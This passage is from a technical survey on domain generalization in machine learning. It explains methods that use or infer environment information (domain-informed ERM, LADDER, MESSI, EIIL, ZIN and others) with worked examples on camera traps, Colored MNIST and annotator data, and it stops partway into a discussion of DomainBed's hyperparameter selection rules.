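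For a camera trap, the second input would be unlabelled photos from the same site. In the earlier example, a blurred photo showed an ocelot with probability 0.75 at one site and 0.25 at another, because foxes were more common at the second. A predictor that also sees the sharp photos from each site can tell which animal is common there and adjust its answer. But it can't learn from unlabelled photos how a site's ecologist labels bursts, because two sites can have the same kinds of photos and different labelling habits. For that, the predictor needs to know who labels the photos.

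Zhu and colleagues therefore allow any metadata $m$ that describes an environment, such as an unlabelled sample, an annotator's age or a phrase like "a pencil sketch". Their method, domain-informed ERM, minimises the same average loss as pooled training but gives the predictor $m$ as an extra input. If $m_e$ is the metadata of environment $e$ and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_e$ is the average over its training examples, the method picks the $f$ that minimises

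$$\sum_{e}\hat{\mathbb{E}}_e\big[\ell(f(x, m_e),\, y)\big]$$

### How much the information can be worth

Zhu and colleagues compare the best possible error rates of three predictors. The pooled predictor sees only $x$, the informed one sees $x$ and $m$, and the fully informed one sees $x$ and knows the environment exactly. Their lowest risks always have the order

$$R^*_{\text{pool}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{informed}} \;\ge\; R^*_{\text{full}}$$

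The first inequality holds because an informed predictor can ignore $m$. The second relies on the assumption that $m$ gives no further information about the examples to someone who already knows the environment.

Suppose two equally common annotators judge the same sentence. The first calls it offensive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. The average is 0.55, so the pooled predictor outputs "offensive" for both.

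| Predictor sees | Answer for annotator 1 | Answer for annotator 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | offensive | offensive | (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45 |
| The sentence and the annotator | offensive | not offensive | (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 |

Knowing the annotator lowers the error by 0.30. Zhu and colleagues bound this gain using the margin $\gamma(x,m)$, which is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given $x$ and $m$:

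$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{informed}}\}\big] \;\le\; R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{informed}} \;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{pool}}\neq f_{\text{informed}}\big)$$

The two predictors disagree only for annotator 2, who supplies half the judgements and has a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The lower bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which equals the gain, and the upper bound is 0.5. With two labels, the lower bound always equals the gain, because a predictor that does not choose the most likely label must choose the second most likely.

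The bounds also show when metadata does not reduce the error. If the annotators' probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the best answer would be "offensive" for both, and knowing the annotator would improve only the predicted probabilities.

Metadata usually identifies the environment only partially. Suppose the predictor's only metadata is whether an annotator is old or young. The two groups are equally common, and 80% of old annotators judge like annotator 1 while 80% of young ones judge like annotator 2. The probability of "offensive" is then 0.76 for old annotators and 0.34 for young ones, and the lowest achievable error rate is 0.29. If those shares were 55% instead of 80%, the probabilities would be 0.585 and 0.515. "Offensive" would then be the best answer for both groups, so knowing the age group would not lower the error.

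A second theorem gives a simpler guarantee. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two independent draws of the metadata for the same input lead to different best answers with probability at least $\epsilon$, then the gain is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the two-annotator example, the guaranteed gain is 0.6 × 0.5/2 = 0.15, half the true gain.

These results describe the average performance of the best possible predictors over new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. They do not guarantee that a model trained on a few environments will use $m$ well, or that it will do better in the worst environment.

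### Annotators and reviewers

Zhu and colleagues tested domain-informed ERM on sentences that people had rated on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They treated each annotator as an environment. About 40% of the labels showed disagreement. The training set had 59,235 sentences and 1,481 annotators, and the test set had 1,419 sentences and 878 annotators. They put the annotator's demographic profile into the text next to the sentence and fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model.

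| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 49.1% |
| Group DRO | 49.1% |
| CORAL | 48.4% |
| IRM | 48.1% |
| D3G, which weights one classifier per environment by metadata | 54.2% |
| Domain-informed ERM | 90.5% |

The methods that predict from the sentence alone all score about the same, as the theory would suggest. But the 41-point gain is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the test annotators also rated sentences in the training set. The profile has twelve items, including age, income, education and politics, so it may nearly identify a person. If the same people appear in both sets, the model could have learned their individual habits, and the gain would be weak evidence that it works for new annotators.

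Their experiment with Amazon reviews is a cleaner test because all 1,334 test reviewers are new. The model predicts a review's star rating and also sees 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Average accuracy rose from the pooled model's 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The gain is small and somewhat uncertain, since the pooled model's average had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. It may be small because a person's writing style reveals little about how generously they give stars.

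### When one classifier suits every environment

Pooled training loses nothing by ignoring $m$ if a single function of $x$ is the best classifier in every environment, because the pooled, informed and fully informed predictors then have the same lowest risk. Zhu and colleagues call such a function a universal Bayes classifier. They argue that most standard vision benchmarks have one, because a picture of a guitar shows a guitar whether it is a photo or a sketch.

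Metadata can still help a model that is too simple to fit every environment without it. In one of their examples, $x$ lies between 0 and 2 in the first environment, where the label changes at 1, and between 4 and 6 in the second, where it changes at 5. A flexible classifier can learn both boundaries from $x$ alone. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so if 60% of examples come from the first environment, its best error is 20%. With the environment as an extra input, it can use a different threshold in each environment and make no errors.

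Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect on PACS, the benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained a linear classifier on image features from frozen pretrained networks, with or without features from a short description of the style.

| Pretrained network | Pooled | With style description |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| CLIP, large | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% | 89.0% |
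| DINOv2, large | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3, small | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| DINOv3, medium | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| DINOv3, large | 95.4% | 96.2% |

The gains are smaller for the largest networks, as the theory predicts, although the medium DINOv3 network gained more than the small one.

This helps explain why complicated methods rarely beat pooled training by much on such benchmarks. It also means that pooling's good results there are little evidence of how well it handles posterior drift. A universal Bayes classifier is the best classifier given unlimited data, so pooled training can still do badly when data is limited. In the version of Colored MNIST where shape alone determines the label, such a classifier exists, but pooled training on 1,000 digits was wrong almost half the time.

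The original Colored MNIST has no universal Bayes classifier, because the best rule in its test environment links each colour to the opposite label. In principle, a predictor could detect this reversal from unlabelled images alone. With the same coding as before, the covariance of shape and colour is 0.4 in environment A, 0.3 in B and −0.4 in the test environment. Because shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, colour does so with probability 0.5 plus the covariance, which gives 0.9 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.1 in the test environment. However, a learner would have to work out this formula from two training environments and apply it far outside their range.

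### LADDER: borrowing classifiers from similar sites

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, apply the idea to camera traps. They assume that sites that look alike have similar prediction rules, so at a new site they can use classifiers from the training sites it most resembles.

The LADDER method first trains one encoder to produce a content vector for recognising the species and another to produce a style vector for recognising the site. An adversary like DANN's discourages site information in the content vector. LADDER then freezes both encoders, fits a separate species classifier for each training site on the content vectors, and stores each site's style vectors as its fingerprint.

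At a new site, LADDER computes style vectors for a set of unlabelled photos and measures their distance $d_e$ to each stored fingerprint. The distance approximates how far the points of one distribution would have to move, on average, to reproduce the other. LADDER keeps the $K$ nearest sites and gives site $e$ the weight

$$w_e = \frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers those $K$ sites and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. With $\tau = 0.5$, distances of 1, 1.5 and 3 give weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The final prediction uses the weighted average of the classifiers' scores. Nothing in the trained model changes.

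The style vector affects only the weights and is never an input to a species classifier. Jiang and colleagues argue that using it as an input would encourage shortcuts, such as predicting an ocelot whenever there is forest. They also prove that adding a style term to a linear classifier's scores is not enough when the content's effect differs between environments. Zhu and colleagues' sentiment experiments fit this result. On one set of frozen features, adding the annotator's profile raised a linear classifier's accuracy only from 45.9% to 46.4%, but raised a small neural network's from 55.1% to 78.5%.

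Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset from *WILDS*, using 64 training sites and their own evaluation protocol. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of each species' F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The last column averages accuracy over the 35 test sites with at least 50 photos.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 42.3% | 11.2% | 33.3% |
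| ARM-CML | 54.1% | 14.7% | 49.5% |
| Site classifiers, equal weights | 44.4% | 4.5% | 34.1% |
| Site classifiers, separate weights for each photo | 58.0% | 14.4% | 48.2% |
| LADDER | 61.7% | 11.6% | 50.0% |

LADDER raises accuracy by 19 points over pooled training but macro F1 by only 0.4, which is less than the variation between runs. So it gets many more photos right without recognising the average species better. A likely reason is that each site's classifier has learned which animals are common there, and similar sites tend to have similar animals. Learning this helps the classifier with common species but does little for rare ones.

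The table also shows that most of the gain is possible without a summary of the new site. Weighting the site classifiers separately for each photo, by which training site it resembles, gives 16 of the 19 points and a higher macro F1. ARM-CML has the highest macro F1. It gives one shared classifier an average of learned features from the site's photos, which is close to the 2011 formulation.

On the *WILDS* satellite images, with each year as an environment, LADDER scored 50.2% and pooled training scored 46.7%. Equal weights scored 49.7%, so the choice of weights accounts for only 0.5 points of LADDER's 3.5-point gain over pooled training.

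Another method, GPDG, uses a Gaussian process (a statistical model of functions) to turn an environment's distribution into a predictor. HEP Journals' *Environment Is a Nexus* (2026) reports that GPDG outperforms existing methods but gives no figures.

### MESSI: sharing structure within groups of environments

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, look for structure that groups of environments share. They point out that if each class's representation must have the same distribution in every environment, each added environment makes the requirement more restrictive. The representation may then lose features that work at forest sites but not in the desert.

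Their method, MESSI, passes the output of a shared encoder to six small networks called experts. A router gives each expert a weight for each photo, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. For each expert and class, a penalty pulls together the outputs from pairs of environments. The penalty for environments $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$a_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha\rho_i)\,\sigma(\alpha\rho_j)$$

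where $\rho_i$ is the average weight the router gives that expert on that class in environment $i$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Other terms encourage the router to choose one expert per photo and use all the experts about equally, and encourage the experts to differ from each other.

The selection is less strict than the description suggests, because an expert that the router never uses in either environment still has a penalty weight of 0.25, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The largest possible weight is 0.96 when $\alpha = 4$, the value used in the iWildCam experiment.

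MESSI's router receives only the photo, so it also has to infer the relevant group from it. Nguyen and colleagues motivate the method with an example that has two inputs and four environments. The first input equals the label in environments 1 and 2 and is noise in the other two, while the second input does the reverse. If the inputs and labels are all $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the two inputs agree half the time and then give the label. When they disagree, the inputs don't reveal which one equals the label. A predictor given only these inputs therefore can't exceed 75% accuracy, with or without experts, but one that is also given the environment can reach 100%. In real photos, the background may reveal the group, in which case a router can help.

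MESSI scored 49.3% on TerraIncognita, a benchmark with four camera-trap sites. Pooled training scored 42.0% with the same type of network, a small vision transformer, and 47.2% with a ResNet-50. MESSI's advantage over pooling is therefore about 7 points or 2, depending on which network the pooled model uses. LFME, another method based on experts, scored 49.5% with a ResNet-50.

On iWildCam, MESSI's macro F1 at new sites was 33.2%, compared with 28.0% and 26.7% for two other expert models with the same kind of encoder. MESSI also did better at familiar sites, scoring 51.1% while both of the others scored 47.3%, so much of its improvement at new sites may come from being a better model in general. Nguyen and colleagues did not include pooled training in this comparison. They also used a different protocol from Jiang and colleagues, so MESSI's macro F1 scores can't be compared with LADDER's.

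Experiments on PACS help to separate the effects of MESSI's parts. Experts without any matching penalty scored 89.1%, compared with 86.2% for pooled training. Matching all pairs of environments lowered the score to 87.1%. MESSI's selective matching scored 89.0% without the two terms that regulate the router and 90.9% with them. Selective matching therefore avoids most of the loss from matching all pairs, but it improves on experts without matching only when combined with the router terms. Training MESSI took 12 times as long as pooled training of a ResNet-50, or 4 times as long with a penalty that needs less computation.

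### What must be available at test time

| Method | Information about the new environment |
|---|---|
| Domain-informed ERM | The same kind of metadata as in training |
| LADDER | Unlabelled photos and a record of which site each came from |
| MESSI | None beyond the photo itself |

A camera has no photos on its first day, so LADDER needs a fallback until some arrive. When there are few photos, Jiang and colleagues suggest using a larger $\tau$ and more neighbours, which makes the weights more equal. But equal weights gave a macro F1 of 4.5% on iWildCam, compared with 11.2% for the pooled model, so a pooled model may be the safer fallback. The photos should also cover the conditions in which the model will work, since a fingerprint from one dry week may match the wrong sites for the rest of the year.

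Metadata can also describe people. A model that takes an annotator's profile predicts what that kind of person would say about a comment. Someone who uses it to moderate a forum has to decide whose profile to enter, and the training data cannot determine which one is right.

### When the new environment resembles none in training

Adding environment information gives a model another input that can lie outside its training range. The model also has few examples to learn from, since a dataset with 300,000 patches from three hospitals contains only three examples of how a hospital's description relates to its best classifier. In the earlier example with thresholds at 1 and 5, a linear model that codes the environments as 1 and 2 will put the threshold for environment 3 at 9, whether or not that is correct.

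LADDER avoids this kind of extrapolation because it only averages existing classifiers, but the average can be badly wrong. Suppose a similar method has classifiers for environments A and B of Colored MNIST. Both rely more on colour than on shape, so every average of them does too. Such an average scores only 10% in the test environment, far below a model that ignores the environment and uses shape.

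LADDER's weights do not reveal such a failure, because adding the same amount to every distance leaves them unchanged. Distances of 101, 101.5 and 103 produce the same weights as 1, 1.5 and 3. Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes the new site comes from the same distribution as the training sites. Even then, the guarantee includes an error term proportional to $(K/E)^{1/d}$, where $E$ is the number of training sites and $d$ is the number of ways style can vary. If $d$ is 6, halving this term with $K$ fixed takes 64 times as many sites. Jiang and colleagues name extrapolation beyond averages of the training classifiers as future work.

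Before relying on the weights, a practitioner can measure the distance from each training site to its nearest neighbour among the others, then compare these values with the new site's distance to its nearest training site. In Colored MNIST, the covariances of A and B differ by 0.1, while the test environment is 0.7 away from the nearer of them, which would be a clear reason not to use the borrowed classifiers. This check cannot detect a new site whose photos resemble the training photos but are labelled differently. Detecting that requires some labelled photos from the new site.

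One can randomly hide a model's metadata input during training so that the model also learns to predict without it. Testing the model on held-out data with metadata from the wrong environment shows how much misleading metadata can worsen its predictions.

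## Choosing environment labels when they are coarse, noisy or missing

A camera-trap photo may come with a site, a camera model, a time and the name of the person who labelled it, and any of these could serve as the environment label. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that medical images can also come with plenty of metadata, such as the device, hospital and department, but that it is unclear how to turn these into environments.

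### Which variable to use

An environment label helps expose a spurious feature only if that feature's relation to the class label differs between environments. On Colored MNIST, the split into A and B works because colour matches the class label 90% of the time in A and 80% in B. Suppose someone had instead recorded the weekday each image was made, and each day's images came half from A and half from B. Colour would match the class label 85% of the time on every day, and IRM would keep using colour.

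The split also has to keep the relationship between useful features and the outcome stable across environments. Suppose the environments are hospital departments, and doctors send patients with a suspected tumour to one department, where 90% of slides contain tumour, compared with 10% in another. The same ambiguous patch of tissue is then much more likely to show a tumour in the first department. IRM would penalise a useful tissue feature because doctors chose the department based on the suspected diagnosis.

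| Variable | What it may capture that the model should ignore | What it may capture that matters for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Background, camera angle | Which species live there |
| Device | Tint, resolution | Usually little |
| Time | Light, vegetation | Which species are active |
| Annotator | Usually little | How that person applies the labels |

Ignoring the annotator cannot settle a disagreement between annotators, so that variable usually belongs among the predictor's inputs, as in the previous section.

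Hospital identity is difficult to use as an environment label because, as Makino and colleagues warn, it reflects the patients as well as the staining. If one hospital sees more advanced tumours, a penalty on hospital information may make the network drop features that only advanced tumours show, because those features help identify the hospital, as the stain does.

More specific records can separate differences in scanning and staining from differences between patients. If the laboratory recorded the scanner and staining batch, these could define the environments instead of the hospital. Two hospitals that share a laboratory would then count as one environment, and a hospital that changed its scanner mid-year would count as two. If age or tumour grade was recorded, sampling the same mix of patients from each hospital also helps. If only the hospital's name is known, randomly altering the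 stain colours during training is probably safer than a strong penalty, because it preserves most differences between patients.

### How finely to split

Coarse labels can average out the differences that a method relies on. If two regions each contain equal numbers of photos from cameras like A and cameras like B, the regions look identical even though the cameras differ. Splitting the photos by camera would reveal the difference, and splitting each camera's photos into day and night might reveal more.

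But each split leaves fewer examples per environment, which makes penalties noisier and leaves more combinations of site and species with no photos. A quick way to judge a proposed split is to take held-out photos for which a pooled model gives similar outputs and compare how often each label occurs on either side of the split. If the frequencies don't clearly differ, the finer labels will probably add only noise. If they do, the split is worth investigating further, although the difference may come from a useful feature, as with the two departments.

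### What wrong labels cost

Environment labels can also be wrong, for example when somebody files a memory card under the wrong site. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by adding artificial errors to the environment labels of training images, while leaving the class labels and evaluation groups correct. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MetaShift, which has cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and NICO++, which has 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass, water and dim light. For NICO++, they tested on two settings that were absent from training.

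The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. SCER uses the average representation of each class in each environment to estimate which directions in the representation are spurious, then discourages the classifier from relying on them.

| Environment labels | IRM | Group DRO | DFR | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 61.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 49.4% |
| 10% noise | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.6% | 48.3% |
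| 20% noise | 50.1% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 46.4% |
| 50% noise | 42.7% | 44.1% | 50.5% | 45.8% |
| From a vision-language model | 57.6% | 53.4% | 58.7% | 47.4% |

Ordinary training with balanced classes scored 47.8% without environment labels. So 10% noise removed about half of IRM and DFR's advantage over it, and at 30% noise IRM scored 46.2%, worse than ordinary training. CORAL, the fifth method in the comparison, stayed below ordinary training at every noise level.

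Most of this damage does not show up in average accuracy over the groups. As label noise rose from zero to 10% and then 20%, average accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.3% and then 72.0% for IRM, from 74.4% to 73.9% and then 73.1% for Group DRO, and from 72.8% to 71.9% and then 71.4% for SCER.

Small error rates do so much harm because mislabelled images from large groups can outnumber the correctly labelled images in small ones. If errors flip the recorded background of 10% of the Waterbirds training images, about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their correct label, but about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are also recorded as being on land. Only a third of the images in the recorded group then show a waterbird on land. If training samples the four recorded groups equally, the background matches the type of bird on 84% of draws, compared with 50% when the labels are exact. With 20%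 noise it matches on 91%, close to the 95% in the original data.

This affects IRM, Group DRO and DFR, because all three balanced the groups in this experiment. Errors also weaken IRM's penalty, because it relies on differences between environments and errors make them more alike. If errors swap a fraction $\eta$ of the environment labels between A and B on Colored MNIST, the gap in colour's reliability is multiplied by $1-2\eta$ and the penalty on the pooled colour rule by $(1-2\eta)^2$. That leaves 64% of the penalty at 10% noise and 36% at 20%. A larger penalty weight could compensate, but would also amplify sampling noise.

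Group DRO may tolerate inexact labels better because it moves weight to whichever group has the highest loss, and a group in which a third of the images are hard will often still have the highest loss. But exact labels had also improved Group DRO less, and its results varied by 3 to 4 points between runs. SCER's accuracy barely fell because exact labels had raised it by only 1.6 points over ordinary training.

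The labels in the last row of the table come from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that received each image, a description of the task and a list of possible environments, such as land and water. With labels from five such models, IRM scored between 55.9% and 59.4%, above its result with 10% noise. Automatic labelling therefore looks practical when someone can name the relevant environments in advance. The results with artificial errors may not carry over to errors that come in blocks, such as hundreds of photos mislabelled because one memory card was misfiled.

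### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

If nobody has recorded a suitable variable, a learner can try to infer the environments from the inputs and class labels. Creager and colleagues' EIIL method does this in three steps.

1. Train a reference model, for example by ordinary pooling, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty on the reference model as large as possible.
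3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or Group DRO.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model mostly follows colour. The split that most violates invariance puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. The original environments differ much less, with colour right 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Creager and colleagues report that IRM did better with the inferred environments than with the original ones. On Waterbirds, EIIL mostly separated birds on their usual backgrounds from birds on unusual ones, and improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over pooled training.

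EIIL depends on the reference model having learned a spurious feature. If the model had instead learned shape, EIIL would split the images by whether shape matched the label, and IRM would then discard shape. If the model used a mixture of features, as on Waterbirds, EIIL may still help but is not guaranteed to find the most informative split. If the model has memorised every training label, it makes almost no errors that EIIL can use to split the images.

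The environments can also match the class labels. Creager and colleagues describe a simple version of their method, EIIL, that groups images by the reference model's output and then sends the two classes within each group to different environments. If every group sends the same class to the same environment, the environment repeats the label, and no feature can have a stable relation to the label. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) introduces EDNIL, which adds a loss term to prevent this. EDNIL trains a network with several output heads and favours assigning each example to the head that predicts it best. In the paper's experiments, EDNIL's results depended less on the initial model than EIIL's did.

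### Why the pooled data cannot decide

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can reliably identify the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels alone. Their counterexample has the same probabilities as Colored MNIST. The table shows two ways to split the pooled data into equally large environments: the original pair, A and B, and an alternative pair, C and D.

| | Pooled | A | B | C | D |
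|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour match the label | 63.75% | 67.5% | 60% | 68% | 59.5% |
| Only shape matches | 11.25% | 7.5% | 15% | 12% | 10.5% |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% | 22.5% | 20% | 17% | 25.5% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | 2.5% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| Total for shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Total for colour | 85% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |

In every row, the average of A and B equals the average of C and D. If the data came from A and B, shape is stable and colour is spurious, but the reverse is true if they came from C and D. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so a learner without environment labels has no basis for treating them differently.

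Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the new environment, while the stable one is as reliable as before. A predictor that follows shape scores 75% if colour is spurious and 10% if shape is spurious. One that follows colour scores 10% and 85% in the same two cases. No single predictor, even one that guesses at random on some images, can score above about 55% in both.

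Lin and colleagues confirmed the problem by building MCOLOR, a version of the dataset in which colour determines the label, apart from noise, and shape is spurious. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The pooled model relies on colour in both datasets. EIIL therefore discards colour in both, which helps on Colored MNIST but makes it perform badly on MCOLOR. IRM with environment labels does well on both.

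The theorem of Lin and colleagues applies well beyond this example. For any pooled distribution of the kind they consider, another process produces the same data but has different invariant features. Methods that infer environments therefore need an extra assumption to work. EIIL in effect assumes that whatever a pooled model learns is spurious. This is reasonable for an ecologist who has seen the pooled model fail at new sites, but not if the model works well there.

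### What extra information has to provide

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, requires an additional variable $z$ for each example, such as its date or its latitude and longitude. This variable need not be the environment itself. A small network $\rho$ turns $z$ into the probabilities that the example belongs to each of $K$ environments. The user still has to choose $K$, but doesn't have to set the boundaries between environments, such as the dates that separate seasons.

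For each inferred environment $k$, ZIN fits a separate classifier $w_k$ on the shared representation $\Phi$ and measures how much it improves on the shared classifier $w$. If $R_k$ is the loss with each example weighted by its probability of belonging to environment $k$, and $R$ is the ordinary average loss, the objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi)-R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big]$$

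The network $\rho$ is trained to find the split that makes the shared classifier look worst, as in EIIL's second step. Unlike EIIL, ZIN splits the data using only $z$, and it updates the split and the model together.

Lin and colleagues derive conditions on $z$ that are sufficient for finding the invariant features and, in a fairly general setting, also necessary. For every spurious feature, some split based on $z$ must change how that feature relates to the label, or the penalty won't discourage the model from using it. No split based on $z$ may change how the invariant features relate to the label, because the penalty would then discourage the model from using them too.

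The date would satisfy both requirements on Colored MNIST if colour's reliability drifted from 90% to 80% over a season while shape's stayed at 75%. If shape's reliability had drifted instead, the pooled images and labels would look the same, but the date would show which feature had drifted.

Using more metadata to define environments does not always help. Splitting the data by annotator, for example, could violate the requirement that invariant features have the same relationship to the label in every environment. Suppose a careful annotator supplied half the labels, which always match the shape, and a careless one supplied the rest, which match it half the time. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in the pooled data, but splitting by annotator makes it look unreliable because its accuracy is 100% in one environment and 50% in the other.

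Wang and colleagues, who proposed learning IRM's penalty weight, also combine the learned weight with ZIN's inferred environments. Learning the weight doesn't help when $z$ is uninformative, because the penalty is then zero at any weight.

### Recent methods that do without recorded environments

Several recent methods aim to avoid recorded environments, and Lin and colleagues' result raises the question of what other information they use. Matymov and colleagues describe a circular problem, in which finding the spurious features requires good environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which features are spurious. Their method, UAED, creates environments by transforming the images, for example by rotating them or changing their backgrounds. It learns how often to apply each transformation while it trains the model with an existing penalty, such as IRM's.

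The choice of transformations supplies the missing knowledge about which features the model should ignore. Randomising the backgrounds in Waterbirds assumes that the background does not determine the type of bird. Recolouring digits would help on Colored MNIST but destroy the useful feature on MCOLOR. UAED also adjusts how often each transformation is used to lower the total objective, including the penalty. This favours transformations that barely differ, unless another term keeps the frequencies close to values chosen in advance. UAED's robustness guarantee covers only test environments that the available transformations can produce.

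DivIL, which adds a contrastive loss to an invariance penalty, similarly relies on random image changes. Wang and colleagues say these changes remove the reliance on environments, but someone has to choose changes that preserve the label.

Rank2Replace gets its information from a vision-language model and the instructions given to it. Feng and colleagues tell the model what counts as evidence for each task. For Waterbirds, they tell it that water, vegetation and sky alone do not identify a bird. When they ranked the parts of each image at random instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.3% to 36.1%. Environment labels can still help more than such instructions. On CelebA, where the environment is the person's apparent gender, DFR with labels from Qwen3-VL reached 84.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.9% for Rank2Replace.

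Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, argue for doing without environment labels in medicine. They work on segmentation, the outlining of organs or tumours in 3D scans. They say that medical datasets rarely include explicit environment labels and that clinical metadata are often missing or unreliable, while scans vary with the patients, the site, the scanner settings and the type of scan.

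A hospital's name may not describe the largest of these differences. In one set of tests, an existing method that randomly distorts image intensities raised the average Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 25.3 to 50.3 when the phase of the scan changed, but only from 83.0 to 84.1 when the site changed. The datasets differ, so other factors may contribute to the contrast, but pooled training clearly had much less room for improvement when the site changed.

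Their own method, MaskGen, gives the segmentation network both the scan and a frozen model's features of it. The frozen model was trained on synthetic scans to produce similar features across scanners and types of scan. During training, MaskGen randomly hides some of its inputs, so the network cannot rely on raw intensities alone. The people who designed the frozen model's training had already decided which differences between scans should not matter, and that decision could not have come from the pooled data.

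Diaz and colleagues prove, under some conditions, that the network cannot ignore the stable features entirely. Their proof does not support their further conclusion that these features guarantee a minimum level of performance. Colored MNIST meets their assumptions about the data if shape is the stable input and colour the unstable one. A flexible network can minimise the training loss by following shape whenever colour is hidden and colour whenever it is visible. When both are visible at test time, this network scores 10%. The case for MaskGen therefore rests on its measured results, which Diaz and colleagues describe as strong gains across a broad range of clinical shifts.

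For photos, a person can supply some of the missing knowledge by looking at a few dozen examples from each inferred environment before training. If the environments differ mainly in background, as in Waterbirds, the split will probably help. If they differ mainly in how clearly the animal is visible, the split has probably just separated the hard photos from the easy ones, and a penalty based on it could remove features that the model needs.

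## Choosing settings and comparing fairly without seeing the test environment

Almost every method so far has a setting that determines whether it works, such as the weight of IRM's penalty or the strength of DANN's adversary. In ordinary machine learning, people choose the settings that give the best accuracy on a validation set from the same distribution as the test data. Someone training a model for a new camera site has no such set, because nobody has labelled photos from that site yet. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete.

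### Three selection rules

Their software, DomainBed, compares methods under three such rules. The first, validation on the training environments, holds back part of each training environment, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This takes one training run per setting, but it measures in-distribution accuracy, so it only works if the new environment resembles the old ones. On Colored MNIST it picks a model that uses the colour rule over one that uses the shape rule. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with high validation accuracy often performed badly on the test environment, and attributes this to spurious correlations in the validation set.

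How accuracy is measured on the validation set also matters. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites work in which choosing settings by average accuracy gave much worse results than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. But computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so developers who choose settings this way have used those labels, even if they describe their method as not needing them.

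The second rule leaves out one training environment at a time. It trains on the others, measures accuracy on the one left out, averages these accuracies for each setting, and retrains with the best setting on all the training environments. This is a form of held-out-environment validation, which means choosing settings by performance on environments kept out of both training and the final test. It suits someone who sees environments as random draws from one distribution. With three training environments, it takes three runs per setting, and each run trains on only two environments, so the rule may pick settings that suit smaller and less varied data. With only two training environments, each run trains on one, so there are no differences between environments to penalize.

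The third rule, often called oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it to see what a better rule might achieve, but they do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They allow one evaluation per setting, 20 in all, at the end of training. Evaluating 100 checkpoints from each run would give 2,000 scores, and the highest would depend more on luck.

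| Rule | Training runs for 20 settings and 3 training environments | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Validate on training environments | 20 | Favours features that work only there |
| Leave one environment out | 60, plus 1 to retrain the winner | Each run has fewer environments |
| Look at the test environment | 20, plus labelled test data | Uses information that a real user lacks |

Another option is to choose settings on a different dataset and keep them fixed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that how well this works depends on how closely the two datasets are related.

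### What DomainBed found in 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight other methods, including Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and DANN, on seven image datasets. They used each environment in turn for testing and drew 20 random settings per method. They repeated the study three times with new settings, data splits and starting weights, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, then accuracy on Colored MNIST alone. Like CORAL, MMD matches feature distributions, but it uses a different distance.

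| Selection rule | Pooled, average | Best other method, average | Pooled, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
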